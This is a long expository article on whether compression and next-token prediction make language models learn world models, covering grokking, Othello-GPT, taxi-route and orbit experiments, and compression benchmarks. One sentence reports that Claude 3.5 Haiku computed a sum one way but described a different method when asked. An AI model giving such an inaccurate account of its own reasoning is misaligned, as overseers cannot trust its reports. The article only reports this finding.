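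Small parameters also do not guarantee a short description, since a small number can have many digits. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured description length more directly. They simplified and rounded a network's parameters as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed size rose as the network memorised and fell as it generalised. Networks trained without weight decay or similar measures never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. Compressing the parameters without simplifying them first hid the pattern, because random detail left over from the start of training took up most of the file.

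This is close to watching the second step happen, since the network's compressed code becomes shorter as the network starts to generalise. But the compression bound guarantees nothing here. DeMoss's addition networks trained on 20 per cent of the table, or about 2,550 sums. With so few examples, the bound is informative only if the network's code fits into about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte. None of the compressed networks was that small, although the one-line rule would fit easily.

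### A different algorithm for the same table

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a method other than adding angles. They call adding angles the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

The Pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two being added. For 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, the halfway point lies at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

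The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8. Every line passes through the centre, so the network can't use it to tell the two sums apart. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. Zhong's Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one of its circles left, and 91.4 per cent with three.

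A small change in a network's design can change the method it learns. The Clock has to multiply features of the two numbers. A transformer can do this through attention, which combines information from different tokens. When Zhong's group fixed the attention at a constant value, the network learned the Pizza instead. Both networks learned the same table, and both methods capture its circular structure, as the third step requires.

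### How language models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else they learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems, such as 226 − 68, with numbers up to about 1,000, and the models answered each problem in a single token.

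The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, to find which components affected the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the problems right. The researchers classified 91 per cent of the important neurons as implementing simple rules of thumb. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the logits of all 31 answers from 150 to 180. A second rule that favoured answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further overlapping rules could single out 158. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised answers.

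*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives an account closer to Nanda's. It describes numbers in language models as points on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that represents the number's size, and proposes that the models add using a version of the Clock. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also mentions findings of wave-like features in large pretrained models doing arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but think they are part of a more complicated mechanism.

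The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 implements a rule of thumb, and its activity is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The accounts still differ on whether one procedure organises these features or the network just adds together the effects of many separate rules.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. The other uses something like a stored table of one-digit sums, much as people do, to work out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

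All these findings concern short sums that a model answers without writing out steps. A model that writes out a long addition digit by digit can follow a procedure that no single pass through the network contains. Within a single pass, though, language models seem to add using partial regularities that work well together, and nobody has shown that one contains a rule as clean as the one in Nanda's network.

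### When a language model runs out of room

Unlike the addition network, large language models have far too little capacity to memorise all their training data. Morris's group gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per training token.

To study memorisation in real text, Morris and colleagues had to separate it from generalisation, since a model can predict a sentence it has never seen. They compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more data. If the reference model needs 40 bits to encode a sentence and the model under test needs 25, the 15-bit difference counts as memorised. If the model under test needs 40 bits or more, none of the sentence counts as memorised.

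As the training set grew, the models memorised more until they reached their capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less and began to learn reusable patterns, which the researchers compare to grokking. This is the best evidence so far for the popular idea that a language model generalises because it can't memorise all its training data. But Nanda's network generalised with most of its capacity unused, so running out of capacity can't be the only cause.

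It is less clear whether grokking happens during the pretraining of large models. The original definition hardly applies, because a model that trains on most of its text only once never reaches perfect training accuracy. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar effect in grammar. It tests a model throughout pretraining on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, to see whether the ability to generalise develops late. It also cites work arguing that the ability to copy earlier text develops in a grokking-like way.

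Varma and colleagues give a reason not to expect language models to generalise in one sudden jump. Sharp grokking requires a general mechanism that is clearly more efficient than the memorising one, with no mechanisms of intermediate efficiency. Predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the mechanisms for these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how fast a model learns them.

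Modular addition therefore supports the second and third steps, but under unusually favourable conditions. Pressure towards a simpler network produced one that handled new sums by learning the structure behind the table. A single short rule covers every entry in that table, while English spelling has many rules with exceptions, and isolated facts such as founding years follow no rule. A model of text may generalise well just by collecting partial regularities, as the models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* seem to have done for sums.

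A network may fail to learn a rule even when the rule is short. Power and colleagues also tried the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which takes only a few more symbols to write than x + y. Their networks memorised the training examples but never generalised within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

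## Models trained on Othello moves, taxi routes and planetary orbits

The third step is that generalising over text requires learning the structure behind it. Text describes a changing world, so a model that keeps track of that world should predict the text better. This is hard to test on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the state of the world at each word. Several groups have therefore trained networks on sequences from small worlds whose states and rules they know exactly, then checked how much of each world the networks had learned.

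### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records only where players placed discs, so working out who holds each square requires tracking every capture.

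*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer called Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of Othello moves. It was given no rules and no board. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token that started out as random numbers, so nothing indicated that B4 and C4 are neighbours. Its task was to predict a legal next move, not necessarily a good one.

One copy trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. A copy trained on a much smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17 per cent. Another copy trained on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02 per cent, so stored games can't explain its success.

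Li's group used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. These probes predicted whether a square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 per cent they got wrong on a network with random parameters. Probes with one extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong, against 25.5 per cent on the random network.

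A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the group also tested whether changing that information changed the network's predictions. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one square had changed colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when predictions made without the edit were judged against the same altered boards. The predictions also followed the edit on boards that no legal game can reach, which were therefore absent from the training data. The average for these boards was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

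*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler representation of the same board. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, but never got above 75 per cent with "black", "white" and "empty". "Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, so working out a piece's colour requires combining whether it is "mine" with whether the move number is odd, in a way that no weighted sum can. With the "mine", "yours" and "empty" categories, editing a square took a single addition to the activations at each layer and left 0.10 errors instead of 2.72.

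Others have repeated the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same probe accuracies. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

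### A board made of local rules

Othello-GPT has eight layers, but a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer that updated its representation of the board one move at a time would need as many layers as the game has moves. The network must therefore compute the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

It seems to do this with many separate rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite a 2024 analysis in which jylin04 and others concluded that an Othello model's computations amount to a "bag of heuristics" and not a coherent world model. Nikankin's group found much the same for arithmetic in language models. Othello offers many such rules. For example, nobody can capture a disc in a corner, so a rule for a corner square only has to detect who played there.

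Nanda's group had already seen signs that the network did not rely only on its representation of the board. From about the 30th move, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. By that point in the game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so simpler rules may be enough. But when the researchers edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions, its moves still changed as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network apparently uses both the board and the simpler rules.

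The local rules produce the right board almost every time, and the network uses that board, so it isn't enough to object that a set of local rules isn't a board. But the rules may produce the wrong board in unusual games, and a probe's average accuracy would hardly show it.

 The worry is that rules which agree on typical games may disagree on unusual ones, and a probe's average accuracy would hardly show it.

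### A map of Manhattan from taxi routes

If two different lists of moves lead to the same position, any continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a test that needs no access to a network's activations. They find two histories that end in the same state, let the model continue one of them, and check that it also accepts that continuation after the other. A companion test uses histories that end in different states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some continuation must then be legal after one and illegal after the other, so the model should distinguish between the two histories.

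The continuation that distinguishes two states can be long, so checking one move at a time can mislead. The paper's example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. It would appear almost perfect on a test of next moves despite having no information about the board.

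The main experiment used real pickup and drop-off points from taxi trips in Manhattan. The group generated routes between these points on a map with 4,580 intersections and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained separate transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths under varying traffic, and random walks.

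By ordinary measures the networks did very well. Their top choice of next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations in more than 90 per cent of cases. For pairs of places that were not in the training data, 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network were the true shortest path. The test with two histories gave a very different picture, as did a test with detours, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. They ran both tests on Li's Othello networks too:

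| Training data | Same state, same continuations (1 is perfect) | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello championships | 0.00 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 100% | 97–99% | 97–99% |

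The first score is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and the pair failed if any turn in any continuation had a probability of 1 per cent or less after the other history. With continuations of 50 turns, one disagreement in every 2,000 turns would fail about half the pairs. So the score of 0.50 for the network trained on random walks doesn't by itself mean that half of its map is wrong.

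The group reconstructed the network's map of Manhattan from 6,400 of its routes, adding nonexistent streets only when a route could not be explained without them. The reconstructed map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. The group then reconstructed a second map from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the flaws in the first could not be explained by a network that had the correct map and made occasional random mistakes. The networks also made more mistakes when the group drew starts and destinations evenly from the whole map instead of following the pattern of real taxi rides. Between 20 and 35 per cent of their routes were then invalid.

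These results count against a strong reading of the third step, because the shortest-path network generalised to new trips without a coherent map. But the rows for random data count against the opposite conclusion, that next-token training never recovers a model of the world. Random walks and random games include odd positions and recoveries from bad moves, which experts and efficient drivers avoid. The random datasets were also larger, but size is probably not the main reason that networks trained on them did better. The routes with traffic contained about 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest paths, and the network trained on them did no better.

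### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether what a network learns on one task carries over to another. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, recorded the positions of the suns and planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. For solar systems outside the training data, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

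Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict positions, but Newton's law also gives the force between a planet and its sun:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had organised its orbits by mass, distance and velocity should need only a few examples to learn to predict this force. The group trained the network further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

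The researchers then trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, distances and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

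The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and predictions that follow no law would also produce a different one each time. The task also depends on a planet's mass, which a list of positions barely reveals because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path. The planet does pull its sun slightly, but the group rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the Earth's distance from the sun, and Jupiter shifts our sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. The lack of information about mass could explain some of the failure across solar systems, but not the poor predictions for a single planet, whose mass never changes.

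*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which takes up the same experiment, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear. The network's design may be part of the reason. Vafa's group mentions that Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law from a network trained on orbits after changing its architecture.

### Why accurate prediction can stop short

The 2025 paper also tests models on Othello. The group gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a small sample of labelled games, and checked whether the networks predicted the same label for two games that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on 20 million games scored 0.703, and one with no previous Othello training scored 0.708. Learning the game had not made the network any more likely to treat identical boards alike on a new task.

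This seems to conflict with the score of 0.98 for random Othello games, but that test measured only which moves the network accepts. Another experiment suggests that the network recovers enough of the board to determine the legal moves, but not always the rest. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, its incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones.

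The same paper shows why with a smaller world. A counter stands on a line of five positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put, with equal probability for each move that keeps it on the line. At positions 2 and 3, each of the three moves has a probability of 1/3. A model that predicts these probabilities has a loss of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on the next token at either position, so it can treat the two positions as one without increasing its loss on that token.

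The difference shows up one step later. Suppose the counter moves left. From position 2 it arrives at 1, where another move left is impossible. From position 3 it arrives at 2, where another move left has a probability of 1/3. A model that had kept only "2 or 3, equally likely" would have to average the two cases:

| Next move | Truth if it started at 2 | Truth if it started at 3 | Merged model |
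|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Stay | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Right | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

Its loss on this token would be about 0.26 bits too high in the first case and 0.12 bits too high in the second, so training on later tokens penalises the merger. But a transformer can avoid this penalty without separating the two positions at the earlier step, because attention gives it access to the whole list of moves and it can compute the position when a later prediction depends on it.

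Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that this is a general weakness of transformers. Older recurrent networks had to compress the past into a summary of fixed size, while a transformer's memory grows with the text. This complicates the first step of the argument about language models, because a network can be a short description of its data even if nothing forces it to form a short description of the situation at each moment.

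### What ideal prediction would require

A model that predicted the entire future perfectly would have no such freedom. It would need a belief state, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. In the example, positions 2 and 3 lead to different futures, so their belief states must differ. If the observer can't tell which hidden state the world is in, the belief state is a set of probabilities for the possible states, and each new token updates it.

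*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found such summaries in trained networks. The experiment used data from a process with hidden states, for which one can calculate the correct beliefs about the current state after any sequence. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points. A linear projection of the network's activations produced nearly the same fractal, though the network was trained only to predict the next token. The match was closer when the loss was lower.

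The 2024 taxi paper proves a related result. If a model gives a nonzero probability to exactly the legal tokens after every possible history, it has recovered the whole world, at least in the sense of accepting all the right sequences and no others. This offers little assurance about real models, because the Connect-4 example shows that a model can be right on 99 per cent of next moves and still have recovered nothing. The third step is therefore valid if prediction is perfect, but not if it is only very good.

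Models still form features that don't help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces where these features come from. Training corrects the activations at a given token by three routes. The first is the error on the next token. The second is the error on later tokens, because their predictions draw on the earlier activations. The third is parameter sharing. The network uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others.

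Rofin's group measured how strongly each route had pushed an Othello network towards recording each square. The total push was between 12.1 and 19.1 on their scale for squares that affect the next legal moves, and between 4.4 and 10.1 for squares that don't. For the latter, the next token's contribution was indistinguishable from zero. The network still records these squares, but less reliably, which is consistent with its boards being wrong but having the right legal moves. Later tokens matter for text too. When the researchers blocked the second route in a small model trained on children's stories, its loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, although it still learned simple grammar.

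### Other data and other objectives

The problem isn't confined to tiny networks trained on one kind of sequence, since it also appeared in GPT-4. Large language models are trained on maps, rule books and physics textbooks as well as the moves, routes and orbits that follow from them. The 2024 paper tested GPT-4 on puzzles about who sits where among three people, and it solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when given two sets of clues with the same implications, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on the test with two histories. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is poor evidence about current systems.

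Longer training also helps. Teoh's group trained an ordinary transformer for six passes over the Manhattan random walks, rather than the single pass Vafa's group used, because performance was still improving after the first. The score on the test with two histories rose from 0.50 to 0.65. With detours at 75 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes rose from 74 to 85 per cent.

The group then changed the training objective with a method called NextLat, which adds a small second network during training to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. If this network succeeds and the transformer also predicts the next token correctly, the internal state must be a belief state. The score rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under detours rose to 95 per cent. A measure of how many dimensions the internal states effectively use fell from 160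 to 53, so the network had become more compact in the sense that ordinary training does not target. The benefit for language was much smaller. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on standard tests rose from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent, and the prediction of ordinary text got slightly worse.

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead matched NextLat under detours in Teoh's experiment, but did no better than ordinary training on the test with two histories. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that it makes a model represent histories that share a future more similarly. They also trained a minimal model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training it to predict two steps ahead had the side effect of strengthening a link from A to D,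 which never occurs in the data. As a remedy, they tie the predictions to the network's later internal states, as NextLat does.

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the objective matters. It tested networks on worlds of 1,024 states with simple rules, such as that moving right undoes moving left. Training covered 95 per cent of the possible single steps, and the other 5 per cent followed logically from those steps and the rule. Networks trained on paths with every intermediate state visible learned all the steps in the training data but did no better than chance on the rest. Most of their mistakes came from treating the two actions as the same. When networks trained on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden, they had to work out where two actions in a row would lead, and average accuracy across three kinds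 of rule rose to 96 per cent.

Something similar happened when they trained existing language models on facts about families. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" got about 1 per cent of the withheld relations right, while those trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" got 73 per cent of the withheld grandparents right. The second wording nearly states the answer, and in an abstract version of the task, removing such hints cut accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent. Ordinary training failed on the abstract task with or without the hints. The models did not learn from either wording to infer "Dana is Ines's child" from "Ines is Dana's parent", perhaps because a parent can have several children.

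A transformer trained on pairs of actions, with the intermediate state hidden, got 95 per cent of steps right when they followed directly from what it had seen, but only 49 per cent when it first had to infer another missing step. Training on sequences of four actions raised the second figure to 95 per cent.

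## Language models used as file compressors

If compression makes language models capable, models that compress better should also do better on other tasks. Researchers can test this with general language models by measuring both how far each model shrinks a file and how well it does on those tasks. They can't test it with networks trained only on taxi routes or orbits, because those networks can do little else.

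Arithmetic coding uses a language model's probabilities to compress text into a file, and a receiver with the same model can recover the text from the file. The two copies of the model must produce exactly the same probabilities, because a tiny difference can garble all the text after it.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) points out that any lossless compressor implicitly defines a probabilistic model of its data. If adding the letter "e" to a text makes the compressed file 2 bits longer, the compressor has implicitly given that "e" a probability of 2^−2, or 1/4. *Language Modeling Is Compression* used this method to make gzip, an ordinary file compressor, continue photographs from their left halves, though the results were much noisier than a language model's. Since even gzip can predict, compression is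 a matter of degree, and the claim to test is that more compression brings more ability.

### Photographs and speech

The same paper compared compressors on a gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. Its largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned mainly from text. PNG and FLAC are standard lossless formats for images and audio, and LZMA2 is the general-purpose method in the 7-Zip program. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

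| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Small transformer, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its parameters | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The language models read only 2,048 bytes at a time. The ordinary compressors ran both on pieces of that size and on the whole gigabyte, and the table shows their better result.

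Chinchilla compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, not counting the size of its parameters. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent of the original size. Its parameters stayed fixed, so anything it learned about photographs during compression came from the bytes it had just read, and its compression improved as it read more of each piece.

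The comparison slightly favoured the language models. PNG was designed for whole pictures, not pieces of 32 by 64 pixels, and FLAC uses a cruder coding method. According to *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), FLAC's method assumes one fixed type of probability distribution, while arithmetic coding can use any probabilities that a model produces. Some of the language models' advantage on speech may therefore come from arithmetic coding.

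If the model's own size is counted, Chinchilla does far worse than PNG on a gigabyte of photographs. Its parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so the compressed photographs and the model together exceed 140 gigabytes. Chinchilla saves about 0.1 gigabytes per gigabyte of photographs compared with PNG, so it would have to compress some 1,300 gigabytes to make up for its own size, far more than the files people ordinarily compress. The model is probably still a compact description of its training text, which ran to 1.4 trillion tokens, or several terabytes.

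The small transformer shrank Wikipedia to 17.7 per cent of its original size, better than LZMA2, even counting the 6.4 megabytes taken up by its 3.2 million parameters. It was therefore a short and accurate description of a gigabyte of text, yet it more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. The larger model shrank all three, but was itself far too large to count as a compression of any of them. The models also differed in training data, as the small one had trained on just 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, but the comparison shows that compressing one source well guarantees little about compressing another.

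### The shortest program

The theory linking prediction to compression is much older than language models. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that averages the predictions of every possible computer program. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so adding ten bits to a program's length divides its starting weight by about a thousand. Programs that predict the data well gain weight as the data come in.

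For any program q and any text x, Solomonoff's predictor S satisfies

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the number of bits S needs to encode the text, and the right side is the number q needs plus the length of q. If some program of a million bits predicts English as well as anything can, S will use at most a million more bits than that program, however long the text is. Over a billion tokens, that is at most 0.001 extra bits per token. The right side is also the sum that Queloz and Beckmann write as L(M) + L(D|M), so in this ideal case the best predictor is also the best compressor.

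No computer can run S. Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that a computer can only approximate it from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that produce the text. There is no general way to determine whether a program that is still running will eventually produce it. Training a network is a much more limited search that adjusts one set of parameters in a fixed design, and S's guarantee doesn't cover the trained network.

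The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built a theory of intelligence by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor. His ideal agent predicts the consequences of each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter also sponsors a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Its rules count the decompression program as part of the file, so Chinchilla could not win. But compression is only part of his theory, because he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, likewise criticises definitions based on prediction alone for leaving out whether an agent can benefit from what it predicts.

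Sutskever used these ideas in a 2023 talk to explain why training on unlabelled data helps with other tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports his main claim as being that good compressors can become good predictors. Suppose X is a huge body of text and Y is a small set of examples of a task. A good compressor needs hardly any more bits to compress X and Y together than to compress them separately, and usually needs fewer. The saving measures how much structure they share. If a novel compresses to 300 kilobytes, its French translation to 320 and the pair to 500, they share 120 kilobytes of structure. A compressor that makes this saving has found the shared structure, which should also help it predict Y.

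Whether the training will help depends on how much X and Y share, which the argument does not establish. Sutskever also treated training a large network as a rough substitute for searching for the shortest program. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a forum post about the talk, recalls an objection from the audience that the order of the data affects what a network learns but not the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

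### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the link between compression and ability on 31 public models and 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. For these three areas, they collected recent web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, respectively, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress the text. They counted characters because different models split text into different tokens.

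Average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation (−1 would be a perfect line) was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. Scores were typically within about 3 percentage points of the line, even for models with unusual architectures. The overall figure is based on at most 19 of the models, because the group tested specialised programming and mathematics models only in their own areas.

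The correlation was so close partly because of what the study included. Huang's group left three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation because they had probably seen test questions during training, and their scores were generally above the line. The study also covered only models fresh from pretraining, since later training makes a model worse at compressing arbitrary text. The correlation was much weaker when the researchers compared general knowledge with compression of code, or mathematics with compression of web pages. This fits poorly with the idea of compression as one general ability.

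Larger models with more training data tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation can't show that compressing better makes a model more able. Bits per character also leaves out the size of the model, which Huang and colleagues treat as negligible for large amounts of text. A model ten times as large with a slightly lower loss therefore counts as the better compressor. The study is good evidence that accurate prediction correlates with ability, but provides little evidence about compactness. *Information Capacity* (2025) addresses a related omission by measuring text compression relative to the computation a model uses. On this measure, small and large models from the same series score about equally.

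Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, checked the result on newer programming models. On the three Python benchmarks that Huang's group had used, they found no clear correlation at all. Some models scored badly because their answers were in the wrong format. One gave 136 empty answers on another programming test. Xuyang's group therefore trained every model briefly on up to 4,995 examples in a standard format, and tested them on several programming languages and kinds of task. A strong relationship then appeared, but as a curve:

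log(score) ≈ a − b × (bits per character)

On this curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If one saving raises a score from 20 to 30 per cent, the next raises it from 30 to 45. The group suggests that Huang's straight line was a short stretch of this curve. The correlation, −0.956, is hardly stronger than Huang's for a straight line, so it is less certain that the relationship follows this curve than that there is a relationship. The curve must eventually flatten, since no score can exceed 100 per cent.

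### Equal loss, unequal ability

If low loss were all that mattered, two models with the same loss would be equally useful. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that they need not be. The researchers generated sentences from artificial grammars, so they knew the true probability of every word and the lowest loss that any model could reach. They trained transformers to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. Then they fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal numbers, to see how well it could identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure:

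| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicted perfectly but was the least useful, because it gave the right probabilities without the intermediate results that made the grammar easy to extract. Among ordinary models with nearly the same loss, larger ones did better on the later tasks. Models also kept improving on those tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

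Flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, did track ability. Liu's group found that the deliberately harmed model's loss was more than twice as sensitive to such changes as the ordinary model's, by their measure. Parameters that tolerate small changes can be stored with fewer digits, as Zhou's group found with image networks, so a flatter model should also have a shorter code. Compactness may therefore still matter between models with equal loss, though Liu's group didn't measure code length.

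Real text is too complicated for a model to reach the lowest possible loss, so this experiment shows only that models with equal loss can differ in ability. Studies of ordinary language models find milder versions of the same thing. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tests. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the amount of weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss isn't always the best for reasoning tasks after further training. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that training data have a much greater effect than architecture on how a given loss translates into performance on other tests.

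*Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) argues that two models with close to the best possible loss can agree on everything that the source of their training text is likely to produce and still respond differently to a new kind of input. Their responses to such input depend on what their design and training favour, and Reizinger and colleagues want researchers to study those tendencies directly.

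### Structure that a limited learner can extract

A low loss can also mean only that the data were easy to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner takes from its data. The measure is based on the model M that has the smallest total L(M) + L(D|M) among all models that run within a fixed computing budget. Epiplexity is L(M), the length of that model, while L(D|M) is the information that looks random to a learner with that budget.

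One can estimate epiplexity from a training curve by adding up how far the loss lies above its final value. In this made-up example, the loss is in bits per letter over four successive million letters:

| Data | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| One sentence, repeated | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 bits |
| Novels | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 700,000 bits |

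The model learns nothing from the random letters and soon learns all it can from the repeated sentence. It takes longer to learn the novels and retains more from them. Requential coding gives a more careful estimate by using a teacher model and a student model.

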